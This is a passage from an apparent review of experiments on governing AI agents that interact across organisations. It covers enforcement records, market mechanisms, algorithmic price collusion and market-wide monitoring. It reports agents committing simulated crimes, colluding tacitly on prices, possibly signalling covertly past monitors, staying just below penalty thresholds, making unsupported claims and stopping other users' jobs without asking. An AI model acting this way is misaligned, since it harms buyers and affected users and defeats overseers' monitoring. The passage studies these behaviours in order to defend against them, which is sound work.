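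One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile asks it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. From Study 2 onwards, crimes also earned a reward. The researchers used pilot runs to find the smallest reward that produced at least ten crimes a day when nothing enforced the rules. The number of crimes therefore doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in real use, but comparing the arrangements can still be informative.

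### How the shared record refuses an action

In CoordX, an agent's software signs each action and adds it as an entry to a record that every party holds. A short document called a type sets out which entries count. Each party's software checks the signature and permission for each entry, then applies the type's rules independently.

Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026), in *CoordX Types*, give the example of a document that several people must approve in order. One rule refuses a decision by anyone except the next approver:

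self.author == self.parent.next_approver

Here "author" is whoever signed the entry, and "parent" is the entry it follows. Any party that holds the relevant entries will reach the same verdict. If something the rule needs hasn't arrived yet, the verdict is "waiting". The record refers to the type by a digital fingerprint, so nobody can quietly change the rules after the others have joined.

A rule can use only the new entry, the entries above it and any that it cites. It can't use the time, or an entry that someone else adds at the same point in the record. In the server purchase, suppose the buying agent accepts a price of $15,000 beneath an entry that sets a limit of $20,000, while the buyer adds a new limit of $10,000 at the same point. A rule that compares the price with the limit above it would admit the acceptance. Both companies could later see the two entries, but the rule couldn't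 determine which came first. To avoid this, a type could require a separate signed confirmation from the buyer's permissions system before an order counts.

The town's rules didn't have this problem, because a punch is a crime whenever it happens.

### Refusing crimes or punishing them

Study 1 consisted of 21 runs of three days each. With no enforcement, the town averaged 12.3 crimes per run, ranging from 0 to 33. When the software signed every action but applied no rules, the average was 8.7, ranging from 3 to 20. Signing alone made no clear difference, since each arrangement had only three runs and the ranges overlapped so much. When a type refused all four crime tools, there were no crimes, and the software refused 87 attempts.

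Preventing crime didn't always keep the agents alive. In one of the three runs without crime, all but three agents ran out of energy and died.

Another version of the type allowed each crime a limited number of times, with limits based on Australian crime rates. No run exceeded its limits. In one run, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching.

Study 2 changed the town's economy so that agents with money wouldn't die just because they forgot to recharge. It also introduced punishment. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. If the software upheld the report, it immediately penalised the criminal.

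In the version with witness evidence, the software upheld a report of a real crime with a fixed probability, 48.6% for intimidation and 30% for a punch, based on how often police in New South Wales solve such crimes. In the version with a signed record, the software checked each report against the record and upheld every one that matched a crime. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

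| Arrangement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment with witness evidence | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment with signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Crime tools refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with punishment than without it, although agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes. But this was a poor test of punishment, because few victims walked to the police station.

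Study 3 therefore let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. Over five two-day runs of each version, there were 154 crimes with witness evidence and 118 with the signed record. In four of the five pairs of runs, the run with the signed record had fewer crimes. The software upheld 92% of reports with the signed record (36 of 39) and 42% with witness evidence (21 of 50).

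The gap between 92% and 42% was largely built into the experiment, because a programmed probability, rather than the agents' testimony, decided each witness case. The three reports that failed when the signed record was used matched no crime.

After 49 of the 57 penalties, the penalised agent committed another crime, typically about one simulated hour later. Most of the other eight penalties came so close to the end of a run that the agent had little time to offend again. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties.

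These results don't show that AI agents ignore punishment in general. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, which *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises, a rational actor obeys a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain from breaking it. In the town, intimidation earned an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay for work, and an upheld report cost it 210. If victims report a third of crimes, the expected penalties are:

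- Signed record: 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points
- Witness evidence: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 points

Intimidation remained profitable in both versions, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. It would have become unprofitable only if agents had reported more than 38% of it with the signed record, or more than 78% with witness evidence. A perfectly rational agent would therefore have continued intimidating others, and we can't tell whether a larger penalty would have stopped it.

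A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor. It was instructed in its profile to seek conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. In a side test, switching off the effects of Influence didn't clearly change the amount of crime either.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the drop in crime under the signed record to the other agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But subtracting those from the totals shows that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for 19 of the 36 fewer crimes. Anchor's crimes fell by a much smaller proportion (15%) than the others' (61%), and with only five pairs of runs, either drop could be partly chance. Only the signed-record prompts told agents that a reported crime was always proven, so that warning may have mattered as much as the record.

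Reporting was risky too. In Study 3, criminals committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Refusing a crime in advance avoids this problem because no one has to report the crime.

### Mediators, courts and contracts in other experiments

Two other experiments favour arrangements that change what agents can gain by cheating. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could make only one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore earned 6 − 2 = 4 points. But agents could take a trading partner's goods without handing over their own, and Ng and Shen prompted each agent to care only about its own score.

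The market ran for 200 rounds. Starting in round 51, Ng and Shen added traders that always cheated, and there were 16 of these by the end. They tested seven mechanisms and a market in which agents could only exchange messages. The score is the average total per honest agent.

| Mechanism | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completes both sides of a trade if both agents ask it to | 1,556 |
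| Changing partners | Agents drop cheats and look for better partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software issues warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents can warn each other about cheats | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed deal pays the other 6 points | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone can see a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint costs 1 point, and a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim receives 3 | 852 |
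| Sanctions | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. A mediated trade can't go wrong if both agents use the mediator, and using it is free. Imposing sanctions leaves an agent worse off, so each agent has a reason to leave the job to others. Ng and Shen also say that the court's fee and its fine for false complaints discourage agents from using it.

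This doesn't fully explain the low scores for sanctions and the court. If agents had left these mechanisms unused, both markets should have scored about as well as the one with messages only. But in the first 50 rounds, before any of the added cheats arrived, the market with sanctions scored 189 and the one with the court scored 206, compared with 318 for messages only. The mechanisms may have made agents trade less or waste points, or chance may have contributed, since each market ran only once.

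Chance may also have affected the results of the attacks on the mediator. Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with cheats that ran on a language model, and rewrote the cheats' instructions six times. The most effective version combined tempting offers with messages that cited real trades and added unverifiable accusations about motives. It reduced honest agents' score by 13.3%. But the first version raised the score by 14%, so a change of that size in a single run may not mean much. The market kept working in every attack.

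*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on mediators and contracts, from more than 50,000 decisions by six models in four simple games. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. A player therefore scores more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does.

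A mediator can change this if the players let it choose for them. For example, it could cooperate when both players delegate and refuse to cooperate when only one does. Two players who delegate then get 2 points each. A player who refuses to cooperate while the other delegates gets only 1, so neither player can gain by exploiting the other any longer.

A contract can do the same through payments. If a player who alone refuses to cooperate must pay the other 2 points, that player ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

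Tewolde and colleagues let the models propose mediators and contracts and vote on them. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everyone does), the models scored 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. They scored 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner.

Reputation did much worse. Players who changed partners every round but could see each new partner's past behaviour scored 0.32, or 0.23 if they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. This gives companies a reason to doubt that reputation will keep unfamiliar agents honest, although a real company could also check an agent's references or refuse to deal with it.

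Contracts ranked first in CoopEval but did worse than messages alone in Ng and Shen's market. In CoopEval, the agents adopted one contract and the software made the payments automatically. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and many refused or let the offer expire. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages only, and they broke about 21% of the contracts that came due. A company that adds enforcement to agents' deals should measure both the cheating it prevents and the good deals it loses.

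Both experiments assume that the mediator follows its published rules and that the software enforces contracts honestly. Studies 1 to 3 in CoordX World also rely on one honest program.

### When the host cheats

Study 4 divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and C had four, including Anchor. The rules banned all four crime tools, and agents could report any crime that got through.

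In the central arrangement, C hosted the platform. Its software checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report. In the shared-record arrangement, each organisation ran its own copy of the checks. The town carried out an action only if every organisation except the author's admitted the entry. It upheld a report only if organisations other than the accused's confirmed that the record contained the crime.

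The researchers wrote a script that made C let its own agents' crimes through, delete those crimes from its log, and file a false report against a random agent from A or B every four hours.

Suppose Anchor, one of C's agents, tries to intimidate one of A's agents. If C is the host and cheats, it skips the check and the crime takes place. When the victim complains, C searches a log from which it has already deleted the crime, so the complaint fails. With the shared record, C's copy of the software still declares the action valid, but C's verdict on its own agent doesn't count. A and B check the action against the type, find a banned tool and refuse the entry, so the town never carries out the action.

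Each arrangement had five runs of two days.

| Arrangement | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed by the script |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, nobody cheating | 0 | 88 | None filed by the script |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints against its agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against C's other agents, and C's own agents filed 15 of the complaints. With an honest host, the central platform prevented crime as well as the shared record did, so companies with good reason to trust a host may not need the more complicated system.

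The agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, as the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop complaining once they saw that it achieved nothing. The agents didn't try to retaliate more than they had under the honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents from the town.

The researchers conclude that agents can't currently be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. The evidence is weak, because every agent's prompt included the promise that "a reported crime is proven from the record". This was false under the cheating host, but agents that believed it had good reason to keep reporting, and they had only two days to learn otherwise.

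### How much followed from the design

Most of Study 4's main result follows from its rules, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. They expected the shared record to prevent every crime and the cheating host to uphold false reports, and would have treated any other outcome as a sign that the runs were invalid. The script filed 11 false reports in each of the five runs, and the host's software upheld all 55. These figures confirm that the software worked as intended, but they don't estimate how often real hosts cheat or how much harm they would do.

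The cheating was also simple. C followed a fixed script and never looked for weaknesses in the system, and the agents had no tools for attacking it. A dishonest company might steal another company's signing key or exploit a fault in the software. The researchers have done a formal analysis and an internal security audit of the protocol but haven't published them, and an external audit is still to come.

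A dishonest organisation might also find an ally. Study 4 didn't test this, because two of its three organisations were always honest. If B had joined C, A could still have blocked C's crimes, because an action needed the approval of every other organisation. But A's agents would have lost their protection against false reports, since B and C could both claim to have found a crime. Signatures should expose this lie, because neither B nor C could sign an entry with the key of A's agent, but only if someone insists on seeing the signed entry instead of just counting the two claims.

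In Study 4, one program still ran the whole town, and it always followed the organisations' verdicts. In a real deal, an action takes effect on some company's own systems. A supplier can make its ordering system reject any order that its own checks refuse, so the shared record would protect the supplier in that case. But A and B couldn't stop C from running an action on C's own machines. More than half of Anchor's crimes under the cheating host were against C's agents, and a shared record might not have prevented those in a real deal.

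The comparison also changed several things at once. The shared record gave every organisation signed entries, its own copy of the log and a say over each action, while the central platform offered none of these. A marketplace could keep a central host but require agents to sign their actions and let each company keep a copy of the log. The host could still let a crime through, but the victim could prove that the host had deleted the entry, and the host couldn't convincingly blame an innocent agent without that agent's signature. This arrangement might be enough for many marketplaces, but Study 4 didn't test it.

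The study also did not test whether the shared record helps to prove a real crime between organisations. Every attempted crime was blocked before it happened, so no victim had a real crime to report. The 92% figure comes from Study 3, where a single honest program kept the record.

None of the four studies included a monitor agent. The central host and the shared record both used a fixed rule that banned four tools by name. Study 4 therefore tests the effect of who controls enforcement and provides no evidence about how well monitors judge. C could have switched off a monitor for its own agents just as easily.

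In principle, A and B could replace the fixed rule with monitor agents and still have a say over C's actions. But the two monitors might reach different verdicts on the same entry, and neither organisation could check the other's verdict by repeating the calculation, as it can with a fixed rule. How well this would work is an open question.

The researchers were testing their own system, but they reduced the risk of bias by registering their plans, reporting every run and publishing the code and data. The narrow set-up is a bigger concern than selective reporting, because every agent ran on the same model and one character committed most of the crimes. The researchers also banned tools that had no legitimate use in the town and didn't measure whether the rules would hinder honest agents.

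### A veto for every organisation

In Study 4, the town carried out an action only if every organisation other than the author's admitted it, so any of them could have blocked a valid action by refusing it or failing to answer. The cheating script never did this, and C always judged the actions of A and B honestly.

This veto comes from Study 4's rule about when the town carries out an action, not from the type system. In the type system, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe it, each party works out its own verdict and doesn't have to accept anyone else's. If C wrongly refused a valid entry, A and B could show the error by applying the same type to the same entries, but the action still wouldn't go ahead.

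The rule for upholding reports has a similar weakness, because an organisation could protect an ally by denying that it had found a genuine crime in the record.

Actions could also stall without any dishonesty, because an organisation's software might be offline or still waiting for an earlier entry. If each organisation is available 99% of the time and outages are independent, an action that needs two other organisations can go ahead 98% of the time. In a marketplace of 20 organisations, where an action would need the other 19, that falls to about 83%.

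A marketplace could require fewer approvals, but this would weaken the protection against collusion. With seven organisations, six others judge each action. The number of approvals required determines how many of them could abuse the system together:

| Approvals required | Organisations needed to block a valid action | Organisations needed to approve a banned one |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 1 | 6 |
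| 5 of 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 of 6 | 3 | 4 |

Another option is to ask only the organisations that an action affects, though someone would have to decide which those are. In a deal between two companies, the veto adds little, because either can already refuse to trade. It matters more in a large marketplace, where a company could use it to block a sale between two of its competitors.

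## Which harms between organisations escape both monitors and fixed rules?

In CoordX World, software could recognise every crime from the name of a tool. Some harms between organisations can't be recognised this way. In these cases, every agent does what its owner wants and every recorded action is valid, but the actions cause harm together, or a message gives its reader a false belief. A monitor that enforces its owner's policy has little reason to object, and a fixed rule that checks one action at a time would allow each of them.

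### Prices that rise without an agreement

Suppose three sellers offer the same computer part in an online marketplace. Each pays $80 for the part and charges $110, and 300 buyers a day split evenly among them, so each seller earns 100 × $30 = $3,000 a day. If one seller cuts its price to $104 and every buyer switches to it, that seller earns 300 × $24 = $7,200 a day until the others match the cut. After that, it earns 100 × $24 = $2,400 a day.

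Whether the cut is profitable depends on how fast the others react. If they match it within an hour, the seller gains about $175 once and then loses $600 for each day the lower price lasts. A pricing agent can learn this from public prices and its own sales, without messaging anyone. Economists call the resulting high prices tacit collusion.

Each agent's owner earns more at the buyers' expense. A fixed rule could cap the price at $150, but it would allow $110, and no one can tell from the price alone whether competition would have led to $90.

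*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models reach collusive prices by themselves. In each run, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate, and they were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. Prices typically settled above the competitive level.

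Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices they set. Some agents were told that a lower price usually sells more, while others were told repeatedly that profit was the goal. The second wording led to markedly higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A marketplace that inspected sellers' instructions would find nothing improper in either version.

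Reading the agents' reasoning might not help a monitor much more. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices, so such plans help keep prices up. But "avoid a price war" is ordinary business advice, and a monitor that flagged it would flag many honest sellers.

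GPT-4 is an old model, but a later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. How a company sets up its agent seems to matter more than the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical goods, a market where standard pricing algorithms usually end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw a summary of past results and only occasionally updated the odds of charging each price. When these agents competed with copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions can miss the cause of high prices.

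### What happened at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software, not language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. There was no public list of the stations that used it, so the researchers identified them by sudden changes in pricing behaviour. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four signs, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals, appeared within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this criterion.

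Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. If the software had simply become better at predicting demand, stations with no competitors should have gained too.

The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The published abstract gives no percentage. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, put the rise at almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted, while Reid and colleagues cite roughly 36%. A summary of a talk by Ershov, posted by MSI (2024), gives 30%, and an earlier working paper by Assad gives 28% for markets with two stations. "About a third" is a fair summary.

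After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. They add that a company adopting such software on its own wouldn't break competition law in most countries, because a violation requires communication between competitors.

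### Valid messages that deceive or coordinate

A correctly signed message from an authorised agent can still mislead its reader, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their shared record can't detect this.

Suppose a supplier's agent tells a buyer that another buyer has offered more for the same servers. The agent has signed the message correctly and is allowed to negotiate, and the supplier's monitor may regard the claim as normal bargaining. The buyer's monitor can't find out whether the other buyer exists. A marketplace could require sellers to log competing offers so that software could check the claim. But the agent could then write that "there has been a lot of interest", which might mislead the buyer even if it is true.

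Reid and colleagues call this kind of misstatement "cheap talk". One of their examples is an agent that exaggerates its need for a shared resource. They also describe agents that find a flaw in the other side's agent and build a negotiating strategy around it. Each message in such a strategy could be accurate.

Agents can also make false claims with no apparent motive. In *Worse Together*, agents that each represented a different user arranged group meals and trips. In 58% of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5, they made at least one claim about a person that their information didn't support. These figures are rough because Opus 5 judged the runs and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. The study didn't establish that the claims made the results worse.

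Messages can also do harm when the recipient understands them correctly. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could coordinate through word choice, or through the size and timing of their bids. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o agents developed the kind of simple signalling strategies this would require. A monitor that searches for open discussion of prices would miss such signals, and training agents to pass that monitor could push them towards hidden coordination.

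### Shared resources and simultaneous moves

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource, even if every agent does what its owner wants with it. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, gave language models a shared fishery, pasture or pollution limit. Reid and colleagues report that models given neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

*Worse Together* tested newer models on tasks closer to office work. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings, and compared one coordinator acting for all users with separate agents that could message each other. The table lists the figure for Opus 5 first, then the figure for Sonnet 5.

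| What the users share | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for running AI models | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of completed changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
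| Group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | |

The overnight budget produced the biggest gap. It couldn't cover every job, so the agents had to decide which mattered most. In larger groups, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Groups that spent more on jobs they didn't finish tended to score lower.

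Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total output, so a monitor that tracked only the group's output would have recorded an improvement and missed the harm to users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

A platform can sometimes write a fixed rule against a failure like this once someone has worked out the cause. In the group bookings, another agent had nearly always sent a message about the user's request before the booking agent committed, but the booking agent often hadn't read it. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

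When agents can exhaust a resource, Reid and colleagues recommend imposing quotas, prices or rationing on everyone. A company that restrains only its own agents leaves more of the resource for agents that aren't restrained.

Agents can also cause trouble by all reacting in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. Each switch is sensible for the customer, but together they cause wild swings in demand for every insurer. Something similar happened in finance in 2010, when algorithmic trading contributed to a "flash crash" that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share values.

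### Watching the whole market

Population-level monitoring looks for patterns across many organisations' agents instead of judging one agent's conduct. A marketplace, for example, already has data on its sellers' sales, their prices and when those prices change. Reid and colleagues suggest that its contract also require sellers to share what their own monitors record.

The table shows one week of invented prices for the three sellers of the computer part, which still costs each of them $80.

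| Day | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $101 | $100 | $20.33 |
| 2 | $94 | $101 | $100 | $18.33 |
| 3 | $94 | $94 | $94 | $14.00 |
| 4 | $104 | $94 | $94 | $17.33 |
| 5 | $104 | $104 | $104 | $24.00 |
| 6 | $104 | $110 | $104 | $26.00 |
| 7 | $110 | $110 | $110 | $30.00 |

Each price is one an honest seller might charge. Over the week, however, the sellers match the one price cut and follow both increases within a day, and they finish with identical prices. The average margin rises by nearly half, although the cost of the part hasn't risen. A monitor could measure how often the sellers' prices move in the same direction, how far apart they are and how far they exceed cost, and raise an alarm when all three look suspicious.

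The marketplace must then respond. One option is a circuit breaker, an automatic pause or limit that takes effect when a measurement passes a threshold. It suits the insurance example because a pause in switching gives the insurers time to adjust. It could backfire against collusion, since freezing the sellers' prices on day 7 would keep them at $110. Reid and colleagues suggest suspending the agents involved instead.

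A transaction delay is a compulsory gap between an agent's decision and its effect. Reid and colleagues propose delays to dampen feedback loops like the insurers', but a delay might also weaken collusion. The cut to $104 earned the seller only $175 when rivals matched it within an hour. If every price change stayed secret for a week before taking effect, the seller would gain 7 × $4,200 = $29,400 before its rivals' lower prices appeared. The lower price would have to last another 49 days to cancel that gain, so undercutting would look much more attractive. However, honest price cuts would also reach buyers a week late.

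### False alarms, private data and the operator's interests

Sellers' prices can also move together because their costs do. If the part's cost had risen from $80 to $90 during the week, the same public prices would leave a $20 margin on day 7, almost unchanged from day 1, and the sellers would have done nothing wrong.

Pricing software may make such false alarms more common. The German study identified adopters partly by a change in how stations responded to the price of crude oil. If software helps honest sellers react quickly to the same costs, their prices will move together more closely.

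The monitor therefore needs to know the sellers' costs, which they would rather keep private. Pooling this information is also risky, because rivals who could see each other's costs would find it easier to coordinate. Clark and Ershov describe "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which competitors use the same pricing software and the supplier's pooled data helps align their prices. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, of enabling landlords to coordinate this way. The monitor would have to keep the pooled data away from anyone who sets prices in the market.

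The marketplace may not be the right organisation to detect collusion. If it takes a 10% commission, it earns $10 on a part that sells for $100 and $11 if collusion raises the price to $110, so it profits from the collusion unless high prices drive buyers away. It might also sell competing products of its own.

A competition authority has less of a conflict of interest, but it needs access to the data. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that such a test would have to reproduce the information the agent receives and the rivals it faces.

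### Public rules with rising penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested software that watches a whole market and penalises suspicious patterns. In the simulation, agents for two firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, without being able to message each other. Each product's price fell as the firms made more of it. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had found that agents in this kind of market divide it between them, with each firm concentrating on one product instead of competing in both.

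Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. The first had no rules against collusion. The second included a written ban on collusion and market division in each agent's instructions. The third used a "governance graph", a public document that lists the statuses a firm can have, the evidence that changes its status, and how it can return to good standing.

Ordinary software, not a language model, enforced the graph. It applied fixed thresholds to the market as a whole, not to single actions. It checked for firms that changed their output in step or produced suspiciously similar amounts, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product. A first violation brought a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was temporary suspension from the market. Every round, the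 agents received a notice with their current status and advice on how to recover.

Each arrangement had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of three models.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
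| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference through incentives. A written ban carries no penalty, so collusion stays profitable. Penalties failed to stop intimidation in CoordX World, where the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. In the collusion study, a firm could lose a whole round's profit.

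The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so much of its effect came from correcting firms after they had begun to divide the market rather than deterring them from the start. The agents' notices may also have helped, because they gave fresh feedback every round while the written ban never changed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

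The collusion score also depends on how much one firm dominates a product and how much each firm specialises, and the software penalised both directly. Firms could avoid both and still keep prices high by each making less of both products. Total profit was 16% lower than in the market without rules. More competition would lower profit, but the fines account for part of the fall. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that penalties can stop firms from dividing a market, but weaker evidence that buyers would pay less.

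Publishing the rules lets a firm check that it was treated fairly, and lets an auditor replay each decision. It also shows agents the thresholds, so they can stay just below them. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a circuit breaker's trigger secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and leave testing against such agents for later work.
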